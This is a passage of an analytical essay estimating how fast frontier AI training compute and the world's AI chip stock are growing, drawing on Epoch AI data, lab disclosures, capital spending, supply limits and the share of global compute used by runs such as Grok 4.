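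backslashN's own worry was about policy. Many proposals for international agreements on AI depend on monitoring the large clusters that can train dangerous models, and if frontier models need less compute than people thought, smaller clusters that nobody monitors may be enough. Nesov answered that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities take. If Fable 5.0 needed 3 × 10^26 FLOP and methods have since become three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10^26.

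### OpenAI's pre-training loss

OpenAI's disclosure came two weeks before Anthropic's and at first sight suggests the opposite. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the pre-training loss of the company's models going back to GPT-3.5. Loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly a model predicts text. It is higher when the model gives a lower probability to the tokens that actually come next. More compute, better data and better algorithms usually lower it.

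*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the AI evaluation group METR, fitted two joined lines to the 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The fit excludes OpenAI's newest internal model.

A sudden surge in training compute can't plausibly explain all of the faster fall in loss if compute had been growing fivefold a year before 2026. Suppose that, over a modest range, each tenfold increase in compute lowers loss by about the same amount. For loss to fall seven times as fast through extra compute alone, compute would need seven times as many tenfold increases a year. If it had been growing fivefold a year, it would now have to grow 5^7-fold, or about 78,000-fold, a year. So either OpenAI's pre-training compute had been growing far more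 slowly than fivefold a year, or better methods produced much of the later fall.

Both are probably true. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that, except for the larger GPT-4.5, the loss barely changed from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years later. He concludes that OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models, and that pre-training improved again from GPT-5.3 onwards.

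gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a reply to METR's analysis, offers a simple account of the turn. OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years. It then fixed the problem, around the time of a model code-named Spud in March 2026, and applied two years of accumulated research at once. By then it also had far more chips than its pre-training runs had been using, so it could enlarge them in quick steps. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 leave time for this, since outside estimates put the largest runs at three to four months. gw doesn't insist that the account is true, but calls it the null hypothesis that other explanations have to beat, and criticises METR for leaving it out.

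That demand seems fair. The account doesn't require a new kind of progress, and it explains both why the slow period was so slow and why the fast one is fast. It also implies that at least one leading developer fell behind the fivefold trend in pre-training for two years and then partly caught up.

The data could also be misleading. OpenAI measured the loss on a small set of text from its own codebase. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, according to Mowshowitz, who doubts it but doesn't rule it out. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens with GPT-4o in 2024. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so without a correction the change would hide some of the progress after GPT-4, but it can't account for a sharp fall in 2026.

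Most importantly, loss doesn't measure the number of operations, so neither OpenAI's curve nor Anthropic's gives the training compute of any model. Both curves also leave out reinforcement learning, which accounts for a growing share of training compute.

### Slowing because of the stock, or for other reasons

The argument that the compute stock must eventually slow the growth of training compute doesn't depend on whether growth slowed in 2025 and 2026. If it did, the cause could have been something other than the stock.

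Chip scarcity is a poor explanation for a slowdown so far. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's spending on compute at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A company in that position can afford larger runs than the ones Kaplan describes. It may get more from using the chips for experiments, reinforcement learning and serving customers, or from waiting for better algorithms before a big run. OpenAI's trouble with pre-training seems to have been technical. Some delays are deliberate. For the run moved to January 2027, Nesov links to a list of voluntary steps by Anthropic to pace frontier development.

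A slowdown like this delays the point at which the total stock limits the largest run. If no run had used more training compute than Grok 4 by December 2026, the largest run's share of the stock would have fallen by about three-quarters or more, because the stock kept growing. That would leave room for a very fast rise later, since a developer with plenty of spare compute can multiply the size of its runs as soon as it has a reason to. OpenAI may have done so in 2026. One or two flat years are therefore weak evidence that the old trend is over.

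## How fast the compute stock grows and whether it could grow faster

Since early 2025, Epoch AI has published growth rates for AI compute that range from 2.3-fold to 3.3-fold a year. The rates cover different chips and years, and some are for the total stock while others are for additions to it. The newest data suggest that the stock will grow a little over 2.5-fold a year for the next few years. At that rate, the gap between the growth of frontier training runs and the growth of the stock is considerably wider than it would be at 3.3-fold.

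### From 2.3-fold to 3.3-fold

The earliest of these estimates, from February 2025, counted only Nvidia chips. Epoch AI estimated that their combined computing power had grown 2.3-fold a year since 2019, with a 90% interval of 2.2 to 2.5, and had reached 3.9 × 10^21 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic by the end of 2024, equivalent to about 3.9 million H100s. It started from a list of known AI clusters, which covered only about 20% of what customers had spent on Nvidia's data-centre chips. It scaled the list up until the spending matched Nvidia's revenue, assuming that the missing clusters held the same mix of chips. It allowed three months between sale and first use, and removed chips as they failed, after five years on average.

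The interval looks suspiciously narrow for such thin coverage. It comes from resampling the known clusters, so it leaves out errors in the other assumptions. When Epoch AI varied the installation lag, chip prices and chip lifetimes one at a time, growth stayed between 2.3 and 2.4, while the total ranged from 3 to 5 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

Epoch AI's January 2026 estimate of 3.3-fold growth a year since 2022 uses its newer database of chip sales, which covers Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei as well as Nvidia. Epoch AI fitted a trend to the number of H100e sold each quarter. The 3.3 is therefore the growth rate of quarterly sales, although Epoch AI presents it as the growth rate of total computing capacity.

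It also happens to be close to the stock's growth rate. The running total of sales in the database grows too fast at first because it starts from zero in 2022. The table below corrects for this by adding the Nvidia chips already installed by the end of 2021, about 0.33 million H100e on the older estimate.

| End of year | Sold since 2022, million H100e | With earlier Nvidia chips | Growth over the year |
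|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.28 | 0.6 | |
| 2023 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| 2024 | 6.9 | 7.2 | 3.8 |
| 2025 | 20 | 20.3 | 2.8 |

This reconstructed stock grew 3.2-fold a year over the three years. The 3.8-fold growth for 2024 is too high because the database has no figures for Amazon, AMD and Huawei before that year. These designers accounted for about 25% of the computing power sold in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's own table, though Epoch AI puts their share of production at under 10% and thinks the gap matters little. Leaving them out of 2024 lowers that year's growth only to 3.1-fold.

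The older rate was lower partly because its data began in 2019, before the H100, and ended before Nvidia's Blackwell chips appeared in the cluster data. It also left out other designers' chips. In the newer database, Nvidia's quarterly sales grew about 2.9-fold a year between the second quarter of 2022 and the third quarter of 2025, while all designers' combined sales grew 3.4-fold a year. That difference is somewhat exaggerated because the other designers' figures start late.

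The two methods nearly agree on Nvidia's total at the end of 2024, but the older one adds more than twice as much A100-generation computing power in 2022. A likely reason is that the older method assumed chip prices fell 30% a year from launch, while Epoch AI now assumes that an A100 still cost $10,000 to $15,000 in 2022 and 2023. At lower prices, the same revenue represents more chips, and a larger stock in 2022 means slower growth afterwards. The newer prices come from press and analyst reports of what buyers paid, so they deserve more trust.

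### Additions since 2024

Growth has slowed sharply since 2023, which a single trend of 3.3-fold a year does not show. Sales rose nearly sixfold from the last quarter of 2022 to the last quarter of 2023, from about 91,000 H100e to 534,000. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that quarterly additions had grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

Growth may have slowed further within that period, but the signs are not statistically significant and may also reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had started shipping its next generation, Rubin, but had recorded no revenue from it by the end of its July quarter. More recently, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, doubled its shipments between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100e, according to *AI chips*, Epoch AI's running list of findings. That is about half of what all designers together had sold in the third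 quarter of 2025. One strong quarter from one supplier doesn't establish a trend, but it is a reason not to read too much into the apparent slowing.

A short formula gives the speed at which the stock's growth moves towards that of additions. Let *a* be the yearly growth factor of additions, and *n* the fraction of the stock at the end of a year that arrived during that year. Next year's additions are then *a* × *n* times the present stock, so

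stock's growth factor next year = 1 + *a* × *n*.

The stock tripled in 2025, so two-thirds of the 20 million H100e at the end of that year, about 13 million, was new. If additions grow 2.5-fold a year, the stock grows by a factor of 1 + 2.5 × 2/3, or 2.67, in 2026. The new fraction is then 62.5% at the end of 2026, so the stock grows 2.56-fold in 2027. As the fraction keeps falling towards 60%, the stock's growth approaches 2.5-fold a year, the same rate as additions.

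| Year | Additions, million H100e | Stock at year end | Growth of stock | Growth gap, training ×4 | Growth gap, training ×5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 13 | 20 | 3.0 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 2026 | 33 | 53 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| 2027 | 83 | 137 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 2028 | 208 | 345 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 2.0 |

The first of these steps is close to the 2.6-fold growth that Epoch AI reported for the year to November 2026. In 2025, Dean expected 100 million H100e by the end of 2027, based on chips becoming 1.35 times as efficient and production growing 1.65-fold each year. The table gives 137 million, over a third more.

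The stock's slower growth widens the growth gap considerably. If training compute grows fivefold a year, the largest run's share of the stock's yearly compute rises about sevenfold between the end of 2025 and the end of 2028, compared with 3.5-fold if the stock grew 3.3-fold a year. If training compute grows fourfold a year, the share rises 3.7-fold instead of 1.8-fold. These figures assume that training compute returns to its old trend, which the disclosures of late 2026 leave in doubt.

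### How much compute the money buys

Additions to the compute stock would have to grow four- or fivefold a year, instead of 2.5-fold, to keep up with training compute on its old trend. Their growth equals the growth in spending multiplied by the growth in computing power per dollar.

The best measure of spending is the capital expenditure of the hyperscalers (Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle). By Epoch AI's count, they owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Their capital spending has grown about 70% a year. Computing power per dollar has doubled roughly every two and a half years since the early 2010s, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, or about 1.3-fold a year. Together, these rates imply that the compute added each year has grown about 2.2-fold annually (1.7 × 1.3).

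Actual additions have grown a little faster than that, partly because computing power has become cheaper. In the sales database, spending on chips rose 77%, from about $29 billion in the third quarter of 2024 to about $51 billion a year later, while the computing power sold rose 2.9-fold. A dollar therefore bought about 1.6 times as much computing power, mainly because Blackwell chips had replaced the H100 and H200.

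Gains of that size don't come every year. Epoch AI lists an H100 at $25,000 and a B200, the first Blackwell chip to sell in volume, at $37,000. The B200 counts as about 2.5 H100e, so the price of one H100e fell from $25,000 to just under $15,000. The two chips came out about two years apart, so the improvement is again 1.3-fold a year.

Buyers can also get more compute for their money by moving away from Nvidia. The newest TPU in the database costs Google about $11,700 and counts as 2.3 H100e, or roughly $5,000 per H100e. This is what Google pays its suppliers and excludes its own design costs, so it understates the TPU's full cost. Even so, a continued shift to custom chips could keep additions growing faster than 2.2-fold for a few years. As with higher utilisation, buyers can make this gain only once, and it does not reduce the cost of buildings and power.

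Josh You calculated for Epoch AI that capital spending would have to more than double each year to sustain fourfold growth, but the figures above suggest it would have to roughly triple. If a dollar buys 1.3 times as much compute as the year before, spending must grow 3.1-fold a year for additions to the stock to grow fourfold. Even if the 1.6-fold gain of 2025 recurred every year, spending would have to grow 2.5-fold. Tripling each year from his figure of $1 trillion in 2027 would bring spending to $27 trillion in 2030. He estimates that $1 trillion is almost 1% of world output, so $27 trillion would be about a quarter.

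Financial analysts do not expect this. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows spending of $416 billion in 2025, $777 billion in 2026 and about $1.1 trillion in 2027, then between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion a year until 2030. If additions follow that path, starting from the 33 million H100e in the table for 2026, and compute per dollar rises 1.3-fold a year, the stock would grow about 2.2-fold in 2027, 1.8-fold in 2028 and 1.5-fold in 2029. With training compute growing fivefold a year, the growth gap in 2028 would be 2.8.

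That path is probably too pessimistic. Analysts' forecasts have recently been far too low even for the current year. The Next Web (2026) reports that the consensus forecast for 2026 capital spending rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July. The path may be flat from 2027 mainly because few analysts forecast that far ahead. Still, it shows that growth could fall below 2.5-fold. Sustaining that rate requires spending to keep rising by 70% or more a year, or chips to improve faster than they have.

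### Memory, packaging and electricity

Extra spending also takes time to produce more chips, because factories take years to build. An AI chip needs a logic die, which does the calculations, and high-bandwidth memory, which feeds it data. Advanced packaging joins the two. Epoch AI estimated that in 2025 the four largest AI chip designers, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, used over 90% of the world's supply of high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, but only about 12% of its supply of advanced logic dies.

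So the designers could get far more logic dies by outbidding the makers of phones and other electronics. In principle, they could have used about eight times as much of the 2025 supply. But they already take nearly all the memory and packaging, so from now on their supply of both can grow only about as fast as the suppliers expand. The memory market roughly doubled, from $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025. Monthly packaging capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all AI chips, grew about 2.6-fold in 2024 and 1.9-fold in 2025.

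These rates aren't directly comparable with the growth of additions, because each new generation of chips gets more computing power from the same amount of memory and packaging. If packaging capacity doubles and each unit carries 1.3 times the computing power, additions grow 2.6-fold, close to their recent growth. Fourfold growth would need packaging capacity to triple every year, which it has not done in either of the last two years.

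Developers can't expect lower precision to make up for slower growth in the compute stock either. Epoch AI thinks they have captured most of the easy gains, because number formats have already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4 and there is little or no room to go lower.

The electricity supply would have to grow as well. Chips become about 1.4 times as energy-efficient each year, so a compute stock that grows 2.5-fold a year needs roughly 1.8 times as much power as the year before. A stock that grows fourfold a year needs 2.9 times as much, which compounds to about 24-fold in three years. AI data centres already had tens of gigawatts of capacity in late 2025, comparable to the peak demand of New York State.

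### Cash flow and borrowing

The hyperscalers have so far paid for most of the chips out of operating cash flow, the cash their businesses generate before any investment, but that is coming to an end. Epoch AI found that the five companies' capital spending grew about 70% a year from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026, while their operating cash flow grew about 23% a year. On those trends, spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Starting the cash-flow trend at different dates moved that estimate by only about a quarter either way.

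Oracle's capital spending had already overtaken its operating cash flow by June 2026, and Amazon's was about to, while Microsoft's would not until 2028 on current trends. The Next Web reports that Amazon's operating cash flow rose 30% to $148.5 billion over the year to March 2026, but the cash left after capital spending fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion.

A company can keep investing after its spare cash runs out. All five are still profitable, partly because accountants spread the cost of a data centre over its useful life. FactSet (2026) describes them turning to debt, share sales and large leases. According to The Decoder, Alphabet raised $85 billion in equity and Amazon sold bonds. But a company that borrows to pay for growth becomes dependent on lenders' expectations.

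Those lenders have been willing. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind data centres and chips for Anthropic, which announced the programme when its annualised revenue was under $9 billion. The largest part is $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of TPUs. A company set up for the purpose borrows the money, buys the machines and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and the lease payments repay the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom covers much of the loss on $30 billion of the debt. Investors lent the other $4.5 billion without that protection, at 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the protected debt.

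Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth, which seems right at the present pace. Investors took some risk directly on Anthropic, and by May 2026 its annualised revenue had passed $47 billion, so their investment already looked safer than when they made it.

The deals are weaker evidence that spending could triple every year. Most of the debt depends on guarantees from Broadcom or Google, and the amount those companies can guarantee is limited. Broadcom and its financial partners describe the TPU deal as the first of a series that could support more than 20 gigawatts through 2028. At the first deal's price, chips for 20 gigawatts would cost up to $700 billion. Spread over two or three years, that would be less than a third of the hyperscalers' expected spending. It would help sustain 70% growth for longer, but it would fall far short of tripling total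 spending.

### Whether AI could pay for its own growth

Josh You allows one exception, that AI could speed up the economy enough to pay for this, and the case for it is better than it may sound. Anthropic's revenue grew about tenfold in 2025, then more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026. Rental prices for AI chips rose about 30% in early 2026, when older chips would normally get cheaper, so buyers evidently wanted more compute than they could get. Spending on AI has also reached a level that would have seemed unlikely a few years ago. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts investment in computing infrastructure at 1.4% of US output in early 2026, twice its share before the boom.

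Just a few years of faster growth in the stock would also delay the slowdown. If AI made enough money for spending to triple in 2028 and again in 2029, the stock would grow about 3.4-fold in the first year and 3.7-fold in the second. With training compute growing fourfold a year, the largest run's share of the stock would then rise by only about a quarter over the two years, instead of growing 2.5-fold.

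Growth in world output would not delay the limit on AI spending by much, however. Suppose AI spending could rise from 1% of world output to 10%. If spending tripled every year and output stayed the same, it would reach that limit in about two years. If AI doubled world output in the meantime, spending would reach the limit only about seven months later. For spending to keep tripling every year at a fixed share of output, output would also have to triple every year.

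Cheaper compute would speed up the stock's growth more. If AI helped to design chips and run factories so well that computing power per dollar doubled every year, the stock could grow fourfold a year while spending only doubled. Spending of $1 trillion in 2027 would then reach $8 trillion in 2030 instead of $27 trillion. Davidson's model includes a similar effect, in which AI speeds up hardware research. The effect hasn't yet appeared in the price data. Epoch AI finds that Blackwell chips still fit the old trend, in which computing power per dollar doubles every two and a half years.

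## How much of the world's compute one training run uses

Grok 4, the largest training run with a public estimate, used about 0.4% of the computation the world's AI chips could then do in a year. It probably occupied 0.4% to 2% of those chips while it was under way, so training runs could still grow many times over relative to the stock. The largest run's share of yearly compute has risen little since GPT-4, even though Grok 4 used 25 times as much training compute.

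### Share of yearly compute

Chip companies had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. Those chips could perform about 2.2 × 10^29 FLOP a year in 16-bit arithmetic at 35% utilisation. Training Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or about 0.2% of that. But when xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, chip companies had sold only about 12 million H100e, which raises the share to 0.4%. If installation takes one quarter, counting only the chips already in operation raises it to about 0.5%.

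The same calculation for earlier models shows when the share rose.

| Model | Release | Training compute, FLOP | Stock just before release, million H100e | Share of yearly compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | mid-2020 | 3 × 10^23 | 0.1 | 0.03% |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2 × 10^25 | 0.6 | 0.3% |
| Gemini Ultra | December 2023 | 5 × 10^25 | 1.9 | 0.2% |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 12 | 0.4% |

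The share of the world's AI compute used by one frontier training run rose about tenfold between GPT-3 and GPT-4 and has changed little since. The GPT-3 figure is rough because the compute stock behind it is extrapolated back from Epoch AI's older estimate of Nvidia chips at the end of 2021, assuming growth of 2.3-fold a year. That stock also leaves out Google's TPUs, and including them would make the GPT-3 share smaller.

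GPT-4's share is also uncertain, and it matters more for the recent trend. If Epoch AI's older, higher count of A100-generation chips is right, the stock at the end of 2022 was closer to 0.9 million H100e, and GPT-4 used about 0.2% of that stock's yearly compute. The share used by one training run would then have roughly doubled from GPT-4 to Grok 4, instead of rising by about a quarter.

Either way, the share grew by a factor of only 1.1 to 1.3 a year over those 28 months. It would have grown 1.5-fold a year if training compute had grown fivefold and the stock 3.3-fold. Growth was slower mainly because the largest known run grew only about fourfold a year.

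These percentages assume that the run and the rest of the stock have the same utilisation. If Grok 4's chips had 25% utilisation, the run used about 0.5% of the stock's yearly chip time. If xAI did all the training in 8-bit arithmetic, the run used half the share shown in the table.

### The clusters behind known runs

A run that uses 0.4% of the stock's yearly compute could occupy 0.4% of the chips for a year or 1.6% for three months. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how many chips the developer used, which companies seldom disclose for their largest runs.

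Meta trained Llama 3 405B, which took about twice GPT-4's training compute, on 16,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI. That was about 0.4% of the chips sold worldwide by mid-2024, when Meta released the model. The unreleased Llama 4 Behemoth, the largest run Meta disclosed in 2025, used 32,000 H100s, which was again 0.3–0.4% of the stock.

If xAI trained Grok 4 entirely at Colossus 1, its data centre in Memphis, the number of chips there puts rough limits on the run's share of the world's compute. Colossus 1 opened in September 2024 with 100,000 H100s and had about 200,000 chips by February 2025. Over the ten months between the opening and Grok 4's release, the run would have needed about 53,000 H100s at 35% utilisation. With all 200,000 chips, it would have taken 83 days. The run therefore used between 0.4% and 1.7% of the mid-2025 stock, or up to about 2% of the chips in operation.

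### The largest data centres

The compute in the largest single data centre is a rough upper limit for most training runs, because developers rarely train one model across several sites. Epoch AI tracks which data centre is largest using satellite images, permits and company statements. The stock figures in the table are interpolated between year-end totals, and the 2026 figures assume that additions to the stock keep growing 2.5-fold a year.

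| Date | Largest data centre | Computing power, H100e | Stock, million H100e | Part of stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 (xAI) | 100,000 | 4.6 | 2.2% |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 (xAI) | 200,000 | 8.3 | 2.4% |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 470,000 | 20 | 2.4% |
| May 2026 | Prometheus (Meta) | 760,000 | 30 | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Colossus 2 (SpaceX) | 1,100,000 | 33 | 3.4% |

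The capacity of the largest site has grown about 3.3-fold a year since August 2024, about as fast as the total AI compute stock, so its share has stayed at 2–3.5%. The close match may be partly luck. When Epoch AI randomly varied its capacity estimates and opening dates within their likely errors, the growth rate ranged from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold a year.

Epoch AI doesn't expect any site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It projects that Meta's Hyperion will have 3.7 million H100e at the start of 2028. If the world's stock is then about 137 million H100e, Hyperion would hold 2.7% of it.

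A developer might use only part of a site for one run. In late 2024 Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100s and said it would train frontier models there, yet its Behemoth model used only about a third as many chips. A developer could also link several campuses for one run and exceed the capacity of any single site. Epoch AI says this is still uncommon, though companies have shown that it works at a smaller scale.

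*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that from 2019 to 2025, the largest company-owned clusters consistently had about ten times the peak computing power that the largest training runs needed. The paper estimated what each run needed by dividing its training compute by its duration and by an assumed utilisation of 40%. The computing power needed for the largest runs grew 3.4-fold a year and that of the clusters 3.0-fold, a difference that was not statistically significant.

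The factor of ten probably overstates the room for a larger run. Pilz and colleagues rated each cluster at the speed of its fastest number format, but the run may have used a slower one. For a run that used 16-bit arithmetic on an H100 cluster, the factor would be five instead of ten. They also estimated some run durations from a trend. On the other hand, their dataset included only about half of the systems behind the 25 largest runs, and some of the missing clusters may have been bigger than those included.

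Grok 4 came after their data ended and seems to have used a much larger share of its cluster. If it trained entirely at Colossus 1 in 16-bit arithmetic, it needed at least a quarter of the 200,000 chips the site had by February 2025, even if the run lasted as long as possible. The comparison also leaves out experiments, which may have used some of the remaining chips in a cluster.

### How much compute the developers have

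The share of the stock that a run can use depends on how much compute its developer has and what else the developer does with it. Epoch AI estimates the compute that five leading developers use for frontier AI, whether they own it, rent it or receive it from a parent company.

| Developer | End of 2024, million H100e | End of 2025, million H100e | 90% interval for 2025 | Growth in 2025 | Part of operating stock, end of 2025 |
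|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.38 | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 4.5-fold | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 0.42 | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 3.8-fold | 10% |
| Anthropic | 0.21 | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 5.7-fold | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 4.0-fold | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 3.0-fold | 4% |
| All five | 1.5 | 6.1 | | 4.2-fold | 38% |

The last column assumes chips take one quarter to install, which puts the operating stock at 16 million H100e. On the same assumption, the five developers used about 28% of the operating stock at the end of 2024. If installation takes two quarters, their share at the end of 2025 was about half. Epoch AI suggests much of the rest goes to smaller developers, companies that serve freely downloadable models, and AI for images, biology, robotics and recommendations.

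The estimate for OpenAI is the best supported of the large ones. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. To convert power into H100e, Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling. The mix affects the estimate because, including the server and other equipment, an H100 draws about 1,450 watts, while a Blackwell chip draws about 2,090 watts and counts as 2.5 H100e. So 1.9 gigawatts could run about 1.3 million H100e if every chip were an H100 and 2.3 million if every chip were a Blackwell.

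Epoch AI's result of 1.74 million falls between the two. A separate calculation gives 1.64 million, using OpenAI's reported $16.3 billion of cloud spending in 2025 and typical rental prices. For the end of 2024, the two methods' results are further apart, at 384,000 and 506,000.

Epoch AI bases its figure for Anthropic mainly on a memo to investors in which OpenAI, a rival, estimated Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of OpenAI's own. Yet Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's. This may be because Anthropic added much of its capacity late in the year, and because Amazon's Trainium chips, which probably made up about half its fleet, may cost less to rent. Epoch AI also counts the chips that cloud companies use to serve Anthropic's models, but leaves such chips out for OpenAI. Including them might raise OpenAI's figure by up to 25%.

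The figures for Google DeepMind and Meta are much less reliable because Epoch AI has reasonable estimates of how many chips Google and Meta own, but little evidence of how each company divides its chips among different uses. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning compute went to its cloud business in 2025. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's work used about 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half, or 46% of Google's operating chips overall. For Meta, it assumes that about half of the operating chips went to frontier AI and the rest to ranking posts and advertisements.

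SpaceXAI's estimate has the narrowest interval because SpaceX, which acquired xAI, has published chip counts for its Colossus sites. Still, Epoch AI has published two different medians for the end of 2025, 615,000 and 635,000 H100e.

### Inference, experiments and final runs

OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between inference and R&D in 2025, which left about 870,000 H100e for R&D at the end of the year. That was about 5% of the operating stock, and final training runs used only a small part of that R&D compute.

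Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that final runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute, including about $500 million on the final runs of released models such as GPT-4.5.

Two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, show a similar pattern. Both went public in Hong Kong in January 2026, and their listing documents disclosed what they had spent on R&D compute over a recent 12-month period, $141 million at MiniMax and $216 million at Z.ai. To estimate how much of this went to final runs, Denain and Wu started from the training compute of the models each company released. They shifted the release dates by one quarter, because companies pay for training before they release a model. They then converted operations into dollars:

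cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour.

For example, a run of 10^24 FLOP on chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s and 25% utilisation takes about 1.1 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $2.2 million. Denain and Wu didn't know the real utilisation or prices, so they repeated the calculation with many values drawn from plausible ranges, such as $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. The median share for final runs was 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai.

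MiniMax's higher figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose cost could be anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo family, the share falls to 12.2%. This is a lower bound because the total still includes whatever MiniMax spent on research for Hailuo.

Utilisation during reinforcement learning is also uncertain. Denain and Wu give a range of 5–20% in the article and 1–10% in its appendix. Halving utilisation doubles the cost of the same number of operations, so the lower range would give final runs a larger share of spending.

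In theory, companies behind the frontier should spend relatively less on experiments, because they can learn from the leaders which ideas work. MiniMax's spending fits this, but Z.ai's doesn't. Three companies are too few to settle the question, but it would be surprising if a leader such as OpenAI needed fewer experiments than its followers.

Final runs can account for a larger share of a company's operations than of its spending. Experiments often leave chips idle, for instance while researchers fix a failed job or prepare the next test, whereas engineers work hard to keep a final run going without a break. If final runs get 10% of the chip-hours at 35% utilisation and everything else gets 90% at 15%, final runs perform about 21% of the operations. Spending is the better guide to how much chip time final runs take, provided the company pays a similar price per chip-hour for both kinds of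 work.

### From OpenAI's compute to a single run

Multiplying these fractions gives a second estimate of the share of yearly compute. It doesn't use Grok 4's FLOP, but the 9.6% depends on estimates of how much compute OpenAI's models took to train.

| OpenAI | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the operating stock at year end | 7.4% | 10.9% |
| Part of OpenAI's compute for R&D | 74% | 50% |
| Part of R&D compute for final runs | 9.6% | 9.6% (assumed) |
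| Final runs' share of the stock's chip time | 0.5% | 0.5% |

The 74% is $5 billion of R&D compute divided by the $6.8 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud compute in 2024. OpenAI used a much larger share of the world's chips in 2025, but it moved so much of its compute to inference that R&D stayed at about 5% of the operating stock. If final runs also kept the same share of R&D compute, their share of the stock didn't rise.

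The 0.5% figure covers all of OpenAI's final training runs in a year, so the largest run must have used less. The figure is still close to Grok 4's 0.4–0.5%, which is reassuring because the two estimates use largely different evidence. If OpenAI had done all its final training in a single quarter, the runs would have occupied about 2% of the world's operating chips that quarter.

OpenAI's compute grew so fast in 2025 that it averaged only about 0.9 million H100e over the year. If OpenAI used the same fractions, with half of its compute going to R&D and 9.6% of R&D compute going to final runs, it had about 5 × 10^26 FLOP for all its released models together, roughly what it took to train Grok 4. To keep up with the growth of earlier GPT models, GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP for pre-training, about a fifth of OpenAI's R&D compute for the year. OpenAI had enough compute for that, but it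 would have had to cut its experiments.

xAI was evidently willing to concentrate its compute much more. Grok 4 needed about 45,000 H100s for a year, which is 22% of what xAI's chips at the end of 2024 could do in that time. OpenAI gave about 5% of its total compute to final runs, on the same assumptions as for 2025. A developer with a much smaller fleet can therefore hold the record for the largest run.

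Anthropic seems to be at the other extreme. Its reported spending for 2025 suggests that about 60% of its compute went to R&D. If so, it had about 0.7 million H100e for R&D at the end of that year. At 35% utilisation, those chips could perform about 8 × 10^27 FLOP in a year. A run of 10^26 FLOP, more than most of its 2026 models used, would take just over 1% of that, or 2.5% if utilisation were half as high. The fraction has probably fallen since, because Anthropic now spends more on compute in a quarter than it did in all of 2025.

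Anthropic has begun to publish some figures on its own compute use. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) lists compute allocation as one of three things Anthropic thinks the public should be able to track. In the week of 13–20 July, safety work took about 6% of its R&D compute and AI-driven R&D about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Neither figure separates final training runs from experiments. A similar figure for final runs would be far more useful than outside estimates, although a single week could mislead, since a final run lasts only part of the year.

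### The share in December 2026

If additions have kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock at the end of 2026 is about 53 million H100e and can perform 5.8 × 10^29 FLOP in a year. A training run the size of Grok 4's would use about 0.09% of that. A run on the old trend, at 3.5 to 5 × 10^27 FLOP, would use 0.6–0.9%. A frontier run's current share is probably between these values, but the public evidence doesn't narrow it much further.

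OpenAI probably has enough compute for a run at the upper end. In May 2026, Epoch AI expected OpenAI's computing power to grow about fourfold again during the year. If it did, and half still went to R&D, OpenAI's R&D chips could perform about 2 × 10^28 FLOP over 2026. A run on the old trend would take 17–24% of that, which is around twice the share OpenAI gave to all its final runs in 2024 and close to MiniMax's share.

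## How giving one run a larger share delays the slowdown

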